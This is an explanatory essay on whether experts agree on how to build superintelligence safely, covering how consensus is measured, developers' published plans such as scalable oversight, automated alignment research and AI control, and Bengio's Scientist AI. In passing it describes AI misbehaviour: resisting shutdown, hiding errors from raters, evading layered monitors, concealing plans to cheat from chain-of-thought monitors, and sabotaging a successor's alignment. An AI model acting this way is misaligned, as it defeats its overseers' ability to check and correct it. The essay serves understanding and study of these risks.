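# Do experts agree on how to build superintelligence safely?

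## What experts could agree on, and how agreement is measured

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, a petition to halt development that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. CBS News used it to explain the term to a general audience in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026). Nobody has built such a system, but the idea is old. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than itself. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive differ widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,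 puts it one to ten years away, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans.

Much of the worry about safety is about alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an AI as having "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its abilities or acquiring resources without permission. He most wants to prevent a "loss of control", in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead. A route to safe superintelligence is a specific technical method, or combination of methods, that its proponents claim would be enough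 to build superintelligence safely.

Experts could agree on a good deal without agreeing on any route. Four kinds of agreement are easy to confuse:

- The minimal claim: a superintelligence that nobody ever builds cannot cause harm.
- The insufficiency claim: no method known today is enough to make superintelligence safe.
- Practice agreement: certain precautions or research areas are worthwhile, whether or not they are enough.
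- Route consensus: a large majority of the relevant experts agree that one named route would be enough.

The kinds of agreement are ordered by how much they would help an engineer, from least to most. A later kind doesn't necessarily include the earlier ones. For example, an expert who thinks an existing method would be enough has to reject the claim that existing methods are insufficient. Experts can also agree on that claim and on many practices, yet have no route to safe superintelligence.

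### The minimal claim, and avoiding the problem

The minimal claim, that a superintelligence nobody builds has no harmful effects, is true by logic, because a thing that does not exist has no effects. The same is true of a bridge or a reactor. The claim holds whether alignment is trivially easy or impossible, so every expert can accept it, and we would learn nothing about AI from finding that they all do.

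It is also narrower than it looks, because it covers only superintelligence. In a 2023 overview of the field, the magazine Asterisk described a group of researchers around the funder Open Philanthropy who thought that AI systems could seize power without becoming smarter than people, perhaps by outnumbering them, thinking faster and running much of the economy.

The minimal claim also doesn't settle whether people can keep a superintelligence from being built. Carlsmith usefully distinguishes several outcomes. People *avoid* the alignment problem if they build no superintelligent AI agents. If they build such agents and lose control of them, they fail, whatever else happens. If they keep control but can't safely use the agents' main abilities, they *handle* the problem. For example, they might be able to trust the agents only with mathematics, or only inside a very restrictive environment.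 They *solve* the problem if they keep control and can safely use those abilities.

Under this scheme, the world is avoiding the problem now, "though perhaps, not for much longer", as Carlsmith puts it. He suggests that narrower AI systems, AI that does not act as an agent, or fast AI only somewhat better than humans might deliver much of the value of superintelligence. But he also points out that safe superintelligent help could make later AI safer, so a world that abstains still faces the threat and has to ask whether it can keep abstaining. The minimal claim is conditional, and whether governments and companies can keep its condition true depends on incentives, enforcement and international politics, on which a machine-learning researcher has no special authority.

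### Agreement about what is missing

The insufficiency claim does carry technical information, since one working method would refute it. According to *ASI Safety*, part of a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, AI safety researchers agree that aligning superintelligence requires a specific solution and probably a new paradigm. The textbook gives three reasons: a superintelligence might find a way around any safeguard, deep learning (the training of large neural networks, the method behind current AI) gives people little understanding of the systems it produces, and the margin for error is small. These reasons support the claim about alignment but don't show how many researchers accept it.

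After confidently stating a consensus about what is missing, the same text sets out at least five proposals for filling the gap, and they differ sharply. One would use AI systems to do the alignment research. Another would base safety on mathematical proof, down to hardware that runs only programs with proofs attached. A third would have an AI learn inside a detailed simulation of the world, with formal checks that it never breaks set constraints. CeSIA calls the automated-research proposal "not a plan but a meta plan" and judges the plans for systems that are safe by design to be far from complete.

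Researchers can agree that today's methods are insufficient for building superintelligence safely and still give a government very different advice, because their reasons for rejecting those methods can differ. One might think the methods need five more years of work, while another might think no method could ever control something so much more capable than its makers.

It is just as easy to read too much into agreement on safety practices. An expert may favour testing AI systems for dangerous abilities before release because she thinks the tests complete a workable plan for building superintelligence safely, or because she expects every current plan to fail and wants some warning. A survey that records only her support for testing does not show which reason she has. Asterisk observed in 2023 that growing agreement that a problem existed had not yet led to much agreement on what a solution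 would look like.

### Ten experts and five routes

Suppose ten experts each think some route to safe superintelligence will work, but they split evenly among five routes, with two backing each. All ten would agree that a workable route exists, but each route would have only 20% support. If a company or government picked one of the five, eight of the ten experts would have preferred another. The chance that two experts chosen at random back the same route would be one in nine.

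These answers are consistent. All ten experts think that some route works, but there is no single route that all ten think works. If only one of the five routes can succeed, eight experts have backed the wrong one, and their unanimous answer to the general question doesn't show which eight.

An expert can prefer one route and still think another would be sufficient. Suppose the eight experts in the example who prefer B, C, D or E all agree that route A would also work, though it would be slower and more expensive. Only 20% favour route A, but all ten think it sufficient, so they have a route consensus. A survey of favourites alone would miss this. Disagreement over the best route is therefore weak evidence against agreement on an adequate one, and researchers should ask experts whether each named route would be enough.

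A single expert can be confident that a safe route exists while doubting every particular route. Someone who gives each of five routes a 14% chance of being the one that works is 70% confident that one of them will work, but thinks each will probably fail.

### Counting agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of experts who accept a statement, but this share depends on whether experts with no opinion are counted. If four experts in ten say that a route would be enough, one says that it would not, and five have no opinion, then 40% of all the experts agree, as do 80% of those with an opinion.

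A share or an average also hides how far apart experts are. If ten experts estimate the probability that a route would be enough, their average is 50% whether all ten answer 50% or five answer 5% and five answer 95%. The first group agree that the odds are even, while the second group is almost as divided as it could be. Reporting the spread of answers shows this difference. For example, the range that contains the middle half of the answers is zero points wide for the first group and 90 points wide for the second.

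Someone also has to decide how much agreement counts as consensus, and should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise, an organiser who sees 65% support can declare a consensus by setting the cut-off at 60%, or deny one by setting it at 70%.

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that experts can have a consensus despite some dissent, rejecting Aviezer Tucker's view that any dissent rules it out. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, yet there is plainly a scientific consensus that it does. Miller also points out that if each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all 100 accept it is about 0.6%, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. Requiring unanimity in large fields would therefore mean finding almost no consensus. Miller instead looks for a view that is treated as fact in research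 and university teaching, with dissenters at the margins. No route in CeSIA's textbook has that standing, since the text presents them as competing options with known gaps.

Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* reviews two ways to look for consensus without asking anyone. The historian Naomi Oreskes read the abstracts of papers on global climate change and found none that took the sceptics' side. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman wrote an algorithm that looks for clusters in the network of citations between papers, though one objection is that a citation may express disagreement. Neither approach is very well suited to the question of how to build superintelligence safely, because few technical papers take a position on whether a method would be enough for superintelligence. That leaves surveys and signed statements. Miller cites the philosopher Steve Fuller's point that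 survey respondents may understand a question differently, and that rewording it can change the apparent level of agreement.

### Who counts as an expert

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman distinguishes people who are experts from people who only have a reputation for expertise. On his account, a real expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people do, and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. An expert must also reach some absolute level of knowledge, though Goldman admits that this level is vague.

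This condition is hard to meet for superintelligence. Some people are experts on neural networks, and some know the alignment proposals in detail. But nobody has aligned a superintelligence or watched an attempt fail, so nobody has a record of correct answers about which approaches are enough. There may be no experts on that question yet, in Goldman's sense, and anyone who polls "the experts" may have to choose them by reputation.

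The two groups most worth asking are safety specialists, whose main work is AI safety or catastrophic AI risk, and AI researchers at large, who publish in or work on AI, whatever their speciality. The specialists are more likely to have studied the routes to safe superintelligence, but many presumably chose their field because they already thought the problem was serious.

A hypothetical example shows how much self-selection can skew a survey of specialists. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers think alignment is very hard and 700 don't. If 20% of the first group and 2% of the second go into safety work, the field gains 60 specialists who think alignment is very hard and 14 who don't. A survey of these specialists would find 81% agreement that alignment is very hard, although only 30% of the original researchers think so. There is some sign of this sorting in practice. Asterisk reported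 that people who expect alignment to be easy tend to regard much of the safety debate as a waste of time. Selection can also favour confidence, since a researcher who believes in one company's method has a reason to work there.

The specialists may still be right, and some of them may have entered the field because they had studied the evidence and it worried them. But the 81% reflects both who joined the field and what they learned, and it is impossible to tell from that number alone how much each contributed.

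### When agreement is evidence

The number of experts who agree on a claim matters because each expert's acceptance is some evidence for it, provided that experts accept true claims more often than false ones. Suppose an expert accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Her acceptance is twice as likely if the claim is true, so a listener who thought the claim 50% likely should now think it 67% likely. If a second expert with the same record independently reaches the same view, the probability rises to 80%. With ten such experts, all judging independently, it reaches 99.9%.

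Independence does most of the work in that sum. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. For two believers, X and Y, the strength of the evidence is a product of two ratios:

[P(X accepts | true) ÷ P(X accepts | false)] × [P(Y accepts | X accepts, true) ÷ P(Y accepts | X accepts, false)]

If Y always follows X, both probabilities in the right-hand ratio equal 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 80% of the time but is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. One expert and nine such followers therefore leave the listener's confidence at 67%. Y's agreement counts only if Y can sometimes notice when X is wrong, either because Y has separate evidence or because Y tests X's reasons before agreeing.

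David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower who chose the guru after carefully comparing him with his rivals does complicate the principle, because that choice gives the listener some evidence about the guru. Still, Finnur Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, concludes that experts who judge for themselves give more reliable joint testimony, other things being equal. Wright (2024), in *Value of independence between experts*, attributes the benefit to the variety of critical viewpoints, because a group that examines a hypothesis from more angles is less likely to accept it in error. People with the same training may make the same mistake even if they work separately.

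Shared training, employers and motives are common in AI safety. Asterisk's 2023 overview sorted much of the field into clusters, each with a common outlook. One formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. Another included Holden Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Carlsmith, all colleagues at Open Philanthropy. Agreement within either cluster is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts. Agreement between the two clusters would be considerably stronger evidence than agreement within one.

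Under Miller's more general test, a consensus supports a claim when shared knowledge best explains the agreement, which requires ruling out luck, a common bias, and a decision to present a united front. Leading geneticists presented a united front in 1956, when they signed a National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation that concealed their major disagreements about safe doses. They did so partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject. Miller proposes three conditions, each a matter of degree.

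To agree, experts must mean the same thing by their words and share standards of evidence. For example, Carlsmith's definition of "solving" alignment does not require methods that would work on the most powerful AI physically possible, or that would let a careful developer keep pace with a reckless one. Some of his colleagues may use the word more strictly. Two researchers could therefore share every technical belief about an approach and still give opposite answers to a survey question about whether it would solve alignment.

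Several different kinds of evidence must also appear to support the claim. This condition is hard to meet now for any route to safe superintelligence, because every experiment so far has used less capable systems. A dozen studies with different methods could all depend on the same assumption that their results will carry over to superintelligence.

Finally, the people who agree must be socially diverse. Miller imagines a consensus, supported by many types of study, that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. He then supposes we discover that tobacco companies funded all the studies. Knowledge would no longer be the best explanation of the agreement, even though the studies had not changed. Jacob Stegenga, whose reply Miller discusses, thinks that rigorous methods for assessing evidence can guard against this kind of bias without social diversity. That may be right for medicine, but those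 methods help less in a field that has not settled what would count as evidence that a route is sufficient. There, it seems reasonable to ask whether the experts who endorse a route work for the company pursuing it.

A diverse group of experts can also agree on something false. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, although the main cause was a bacterium. Miller traces the error to several separate influences that happened to favor the same conclusion: a prestigious early paper, a plausible theory that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies with little reason to want a one-time cure. Rival AI companies could likewise agree for reasons other than knowledge, since all of them benefit if the public believes superintelligence can be made safe.

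Disagreement needs the same careful interpretation. Experts may fail to agree on a truth that some of them already know, because they misunderstand or dislike one another. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, whose account Miller also reviews, considers dissent healthy when rival theories each have some empirical success and researchers are spread among them in proportion to that success. On her view, the ten experts with their five routes might be dividing their effort sensibly, provided that each route has produced some results.

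## Published plans that extend today's training methods

The companies building the most capable AI systems employ many of the people working to make them safe, and several publish research plans. A plan is good evidence of which methods its writers think deserve years of work, but weaker evidence that they think those methods will be enough, because a company may also fund a method that improves its current products or can be finished sooner than a better alternative. Who signed the plan also matters, since a paper by a company's safety researchers doesn't bind its executives.

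The three developers with the longest records of safety research are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. All three train their models partly on human judgements and are looking for ways to extend this training to systems that outperform the people supervising them.

### How models learn from human judgements

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. The result writes fluently but has no particular tendency to be helpful or honest, so they train it further on people's opinions of its answers. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

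1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choices. It gives every answer a score, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores mean even odds, while a lead of two points means an 88% chance.
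3. Developers adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher scores.

The model therefore learns to write what people approve of, which is the same as what they want only if they can tell good answers from bad ones.

Suppose a model can write either a sound answer or a more polished one with a hidden error, and people choose the polished answer unless they notice the error. If they notice it 90% of the time, the reward model learns to score the sound answer 2.2 points higher, and training makes sound answers more common. If the subject is harder and people notice the error only 30% of the time, the sound answer scores 0.8 points lower, and the same procedure trains the model to make hidden errors. Hiring more people of the same ability wouldn't help, because a bigger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the same 30%.

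Developers can avoid relying on human judgement where a computer can check the answer, such as by running tests on a program. But there is no such check for whether a long-term economic plan is wise or an argument about AI safety is sound.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the research plan of DeepMind's safety team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap in ability between a system and its overseer widens, especially when the system works at machine speed and scale. They conclude that people will need help from AI to supervise sufficiently powerful systems.

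### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight, which DeepMind calls "amplified oversight", means methods that let people judge work they could not judge alone, often with help from AI. Shah and colleagues describe good oversight as a key focus across the field, which is a sign of agreement on practice.

In a method called debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers to a question and a person decides which made the better case. Developers reward the winner, so each copy gains by exposing the other's errors. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

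Debate is attractive because the judge has to check very little. Suppose an answer rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. The bottom level then has a million claims, far too many for anyone to read. In a debate, one copy of the model disputes one of the top ten claims, the other defends it with the ten claims beneath it, and the first copy disputes one of those. After six rounds they reach a single claim at the bottom, which is the only one the judge has to check. If both copies argue as well as possible and the judge gets that claim right, the honest side wins.

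Real debates may not meet those conditions. An honest copy might recognize that an argument is wrong without finding the false step, particularly if the error comes from many small exaggerations that each look plausible. The judge may also prefer the more fluent speaker.

AI-assisted review is simpler. One model does the work, a second model lists the errors in it, and a person uses the list to judge the work. In the earlier example, a critic that raised the share of errors people noticed from 30% to 80% would put the sound answer 1.4 points ahead instead of 0.8 points behind. People would only have to confirm each error, which is often easier than finding it. But a critic can also miss errors or invent them, and the list doesn't help someone who can't tell an invented error from a real one.

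Both methods need reasonably trustworthy helpers. One way to get them is to train a critic on work that people can check, use it to supervise a slightly more capable model, and then use that model as the next critic. This works only if good behaviour carries over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. Shah and colleagues treat this as a separate research problem, which they call robust training. Assuming they have good oversight to train a model with, they want to know which tasks they must supervise for the model to behave well on all the others.

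### Automated alignment research

Scalable oversight uses AI to help people check work. Automated alignment research goes further by using AI systems to do the research needed to align more capable systems. Developers would train a model about as good as a human researcher, test whether they could trust it, and run many copies of it on the problem of aligning a somewhat more capable model. That model would then help align its successor. Developers could start this plan without knowing how to align a superintelligence, but they would need to know how to align the first automated researcher, and each generation would have to succeed in aligning the next.

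OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, according to Longterm Wiki. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI accepted that training methods based on human supervision would not scale to superintelligence. The team's main goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. It planned to use scalable oversight, adversarial testing and automated interpretability (using AI to work out what is happening inside a model).

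The programme lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike publicly criticised the company's priorities and said his team had struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic to work on the same methods. The team's end is therefore poor evidence against automated alignment research, but it shows that a company can abandon a safety programme well before its deadline.

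OpenAI has reorganised its safety work since then. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reported that the company had closed a different group, the Mission Alignment team, and given its members other roles. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, a current team studies how to supervise, constrain and correct increasingly intelligent systems, and builds tools that review code and monitor OpenAI's coding agent.

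OpenAI still wants an automated researcher, but no longer one devoted to alignment. It aims to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Such a system could be used for alignment research, or only to make models more capable. Some of this work is already automated. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own.

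### Does delegation only postpone the problem?

Critics object that handing alignment to AI doesn't solve the hard part of the problem. To rely on an AI system's alignment research, people must either have aligned that system already or be able to check its results. Otherwise they won't know whether its solution works, because the system might make an honest mistake or, if it is misaligned, might deliberately recommend a method that leaves its successor misaligned too. CeSIA raises this objection in its remark, quoted earlier, that the proposal is only "a meta plan".

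Critics also worry because a company has to build a very capable system before it can find out whether to trust the system with alignment. Fortune reports that many safety experts fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their more capable successors with little human intervention. Others hope the process will produce a breakthrough in alignment.

The developers reply that the steps can be small. The first automated researcher would only have to be about as capable as a person, so people could still test it and understand much of its work. Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities will not jump suddenly when computing power and research effort grow gradually. If they are right, researchers can test their methods on each generation and find mistaken assumptions before the systems become much more powerful.

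They also think people may have to hand more of the safety work to AI. If AI systems automate research and development, progress could speed up so much that people have very little time to notice new problems and respond. Shah and colleagues note that others could adapt DeepMind's plan to build an automated safety researcher, though that isn't its main aim.

The two sides disagree about whether the risk of failure falls or rises as each generation aligns the next. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of correctly aligning its successor. The chance that ten generations all succeed is 60%. If the 5% risk of failure halves with every generation, because better researchers catch more mistakes, the chance of success never falls below about 90%, however long the chain. If the risk doubles instead, because each system is harder to understand and better at hiding its faults, the chance of success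 falls to 8% after only five generations. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows which way the real risk would move.

The reply is more convincing for an automated researcher's experiments and proofs, which people can rerun or check, than for arguments that a method will keep working on systems far more capable than any in existence. A route to safe superintelligence would need such an argument, which is much harder to check because nobody can test its conclusion until those systems exist.

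### Layered safeguards

Because any single method might fail, all three developers combine training with other methods. Interpretability may reveal a dangerous goal that the model's answers don't show. Monitors, often other AI models, watch for suspicious actions or read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers can also restrict which files, tools and networks a model can reach. Safeguards meant to prevent serious harm even if a model is misaligned are called AI control.

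The case for layering safeguards depends on them failing independently. If five safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous actions and fail independently, one action in 100,000 gets through. But if there is a 1% chance that the model understands all five well enough to evade them together, the chance that a dangerous action gets through rises to about 1%. That is a thousand times higher, and a sixth safeguard of the same kind would barely reduce it. A system much more capable than its designers is the most likely to find a weakness that all the layers share.

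OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges the company's safety layers by stage. During research, OpenAI uses isolated computing environments. When staff begin to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. When the public gets access, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had earlier presented a different set of five layers, starting with the values a system pursues and ending with the security of the system around it.

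DeepMind's plan has two lines of defence and uses interpretability to support both. The first is to train the model, using amplified oversight, not to pursue misaligned goals. The second is to limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, in case the training fails.

DeepMind and OpenAI both see a risk in using a chain-of-thought monitor to train a model. If developers penalise the model whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat, it can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing the plan down, and both earn the same reward. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind therefore suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor's findings out of training. OpenAI urges similar caution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies. OpenAI also told the institute that it had accidentally graded the chains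 of thought of some released models during training. It corrected the mistake and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor.

### What the plans cover

DeepMind's plan covers systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but not superintelligence. Shah and colleagues leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, along with the possibility that a system's goals drift over time. However, they see no fundamental barrier that would limit AI to the human level, and think it plausible that developers will build powerful systems by 2030.

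Because of that date, they favour methods that developers can quickly add to current training. They acknowledge that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but are unsure that these would be ready in time. A researcher could accept this reasoning and still believe that a slower route would be safer, so the plan doesn't show that DeepMind's safety team considers extending today's training the best route. The team also calls the approach exploratory.

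DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in April 2026, is a policy for managing dangerous capabilities. It sets a threshold for AI systems that can automate AI research, and an earlier warning level for systems that can act stealthily and understand their own situation. The first version committed the company to pausing development or deployment in some circumstances, but the Future of Life Institute found no such commitment in the current version.

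Anthropic's published plan depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. In 2023 the company described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios and listed six research areas, including scalable oversight and interpretability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that he wanted interpretability tools able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Sam Bowman, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has proposed overlapping safeguards and continuous testing, so that later checks catch what earlier ones miss. These proposals assume that developers will notice misalignment in time to correct it. None is a worked-out method for superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute found no explicit strategy from Anthropic for keeping even AGI aligned or under control.

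The latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that the institute examined, from April 2026, deals with a nearer threshold, automated AI research. If a model crosses it and Anthropic has removed important information from its risk report, the policy requires an outside review of the report. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe. It now commits to a delay only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

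OpenAI has recently said the most about superintelligence itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, they argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Under the proposal, companies would have to show adequate safeguards before their models passed each agreed threshold, and the limits could change as confidence in alignment and safety methods grew.

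Altman and Brockman argue that safe superintelligence would require some limit on its abilities, even if alignment were solved. Their proposal relies on measuring those abilities. They suggest starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. InfoCom reports that Pachocki admitted perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

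OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", accepts that such rigour will be difficult for AI, and does not claim to have the safeguards ready. Pachocki, a senior researcher at OpenAI, wrote in the same month that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web. This is close to the insufficiency claim, and his employer would benefit if the opposite were true. But it is one person's judgement about the pace of development, and he did not say that the current methods could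 never be made sufficient.

Some critics think the developers also lack a plan for what comes after alignment. In *AI #197*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi argues that companies should stop trying to build superintelligence if they can't produce a good plan even for an aligned one. He says that rejecting a future in which people hand control to AI doesn't explain how people would keep control.

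### Grades for existential safety

The AI Safety Index is the most systematic outside assessment of these plans. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ for existential safety and Google DeepMind received a D. The other six companies, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, received an F. According to the index's summary, no company exceeded a C−, but the highest grade in its table is a D+. The best grade in the previous edition was a D, according to The Independent.

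Seven reviewers graded the companies across six categories:

- Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng, who are academic AI researchers
- Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford
- Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode

The institute chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Its staff gathered public documents and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine completed. To grade existential safety, the reviewers considered each company's strategy, internal monitoring, safety research and support for outside researchers. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each factor, and the institute averaged their grades.

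The grades are based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, so they don't reflect OpenAI's proposals from the autumn. Reviewers also had to rely largely on what companies disclose, so they couldn't easily tell a poor plan from an unpublished one.

One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risks "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another criticised the reliance on interpretability, arguing that "detection is not prevention" and that looking inside a model ignores the setting where people use it. A reviewer also doubted alignment as the main strategy, because some of the worst harms so far have come from models that complied too readily with their users. The institute found that none of the three leading developers had published a numerical limit on the risk that its alignment or control methods would fail.

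The Future of Life Institute campaigns on this issue. It launched the Statement on Superintelligence, and the index covers whether companies have endorsed that statement, although under information sharing rather than existential safety. Some reviewers campaign too. Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and in a comment published with the grades, he called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A panel chosen by a different organisation might have graded more generously, but the developers' own publications also show the gap this panel identified. DeepMind's safety team sets superintelligence aside, and OpenAI describes proper safety cases as an aspiration.

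The reviewers graded companies, and only indirectly their methods. The institute's standard for a strategy is a detailed agenda that is highly likely to solve the core problems of alignment and control very soon. A reviewer who thought that debate or automated alignment research would eventually work could still give a low grade to a company that had not shown how. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so a D+ might reflect broad agreement or a mix of Cs and Fs.

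## Published proposals for a different route, and the view that none exists

Some researchers think the training methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind want to extend are a source of danger. A model that learns to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and a model rewarded for winning people's approval may learn to manipulate them. These researchers would rather build an AI that only makes predictions, require a mathematical guarantee of safety before an AI can act, or build one that is unsure what people want. Others think no safe route exists yet, or that none ever will.

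### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, believes an AI can be extremely capable without being an agent, a system that acts to achieve goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worked out the mathematics of its main component. Ten of the 16 researchers behind the 2026 paper work at LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded to develop such systems.

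Developers would begin by relabelling the training data. An ordinary language model that reads "the Earth is flat" learns to write sentences like it. Scientist AI would instead receive a record that a named source made this claim on a certain date. Only direct measurements, proven statements and computed results would count as observed facts. The system would treat the claim itself as a hypothesis and estimate how likely it is to be true, given the rest of the data. In the same way, it could learn that people lie to escape punishment without learning to lie.

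The main component, the Predictor, takes a question and returns a probability. Developers train it towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from starting assumptions about the world and all the evidence in the data. Another component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true.

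The most important rule is that developers may never adjust the Predictor based on what happens after people use its answers. Suppose it predicts that a bank will fail, and customers respond by withdrawing their money, which makes the bank fail. Rewarding the Predictor for being right would also reward it for causing the failure. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the data fixed during each training run. A later version could learn about the bank, but only as one more historical record.

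The Predictor can't act, so ordinary software around it decides what to do with its answers. The same software can check the actions of a separate AI agent. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and the software compares the forecast with fixed limits. The software can then let the agent proceed, ask a person for approval, or block the patch and switch to a safer option.

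The proposed guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system takes an action to the odds if it abstains. If the chance of harm is 0.1% without the action and 1% with it, the action raises the odds about tenfold. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the action. It would also block an action that raised the chance of harm from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, because the ratio is the same.

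Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of serious harm too far even behind the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ R × C

If all possible Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training begins. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

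They expect R to be tiny because a Predictor could cause a disaster only by underestimating harm on many questions in a coordinated way, which random errors would rarely do. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. These are reasonable arguments, but the theorem doesn't supply either number, and its practical value depends on both.

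A Predictor might still learn something dangerous that never appears in its answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must state its reasoning in plain language and the Predictor checks each step, so a false explanation would tend to produce inconsistent probabilities. They admit this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a neural network might hold information it cannot express in words.

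Scientist AI would also be easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone could keep asking it how to achieve a goal, carry out its advice and feed back the results. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk* (2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence), thinks that companies will build agents anyway, because personal assistants, trading systems and military robots all work better with more independence. Bengio replies that Scientist AI could guard those agents, backed by security measures and laws. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover agents that people build around the Predictor, though. It also excludes deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data, and the effects of several Predictors interacting.

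Much of the engineering remains to be done. The 2026 paper specifies what the relabelling must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it. Developers also couldn't start from an existing language model, since it would already have learned to imitate people.

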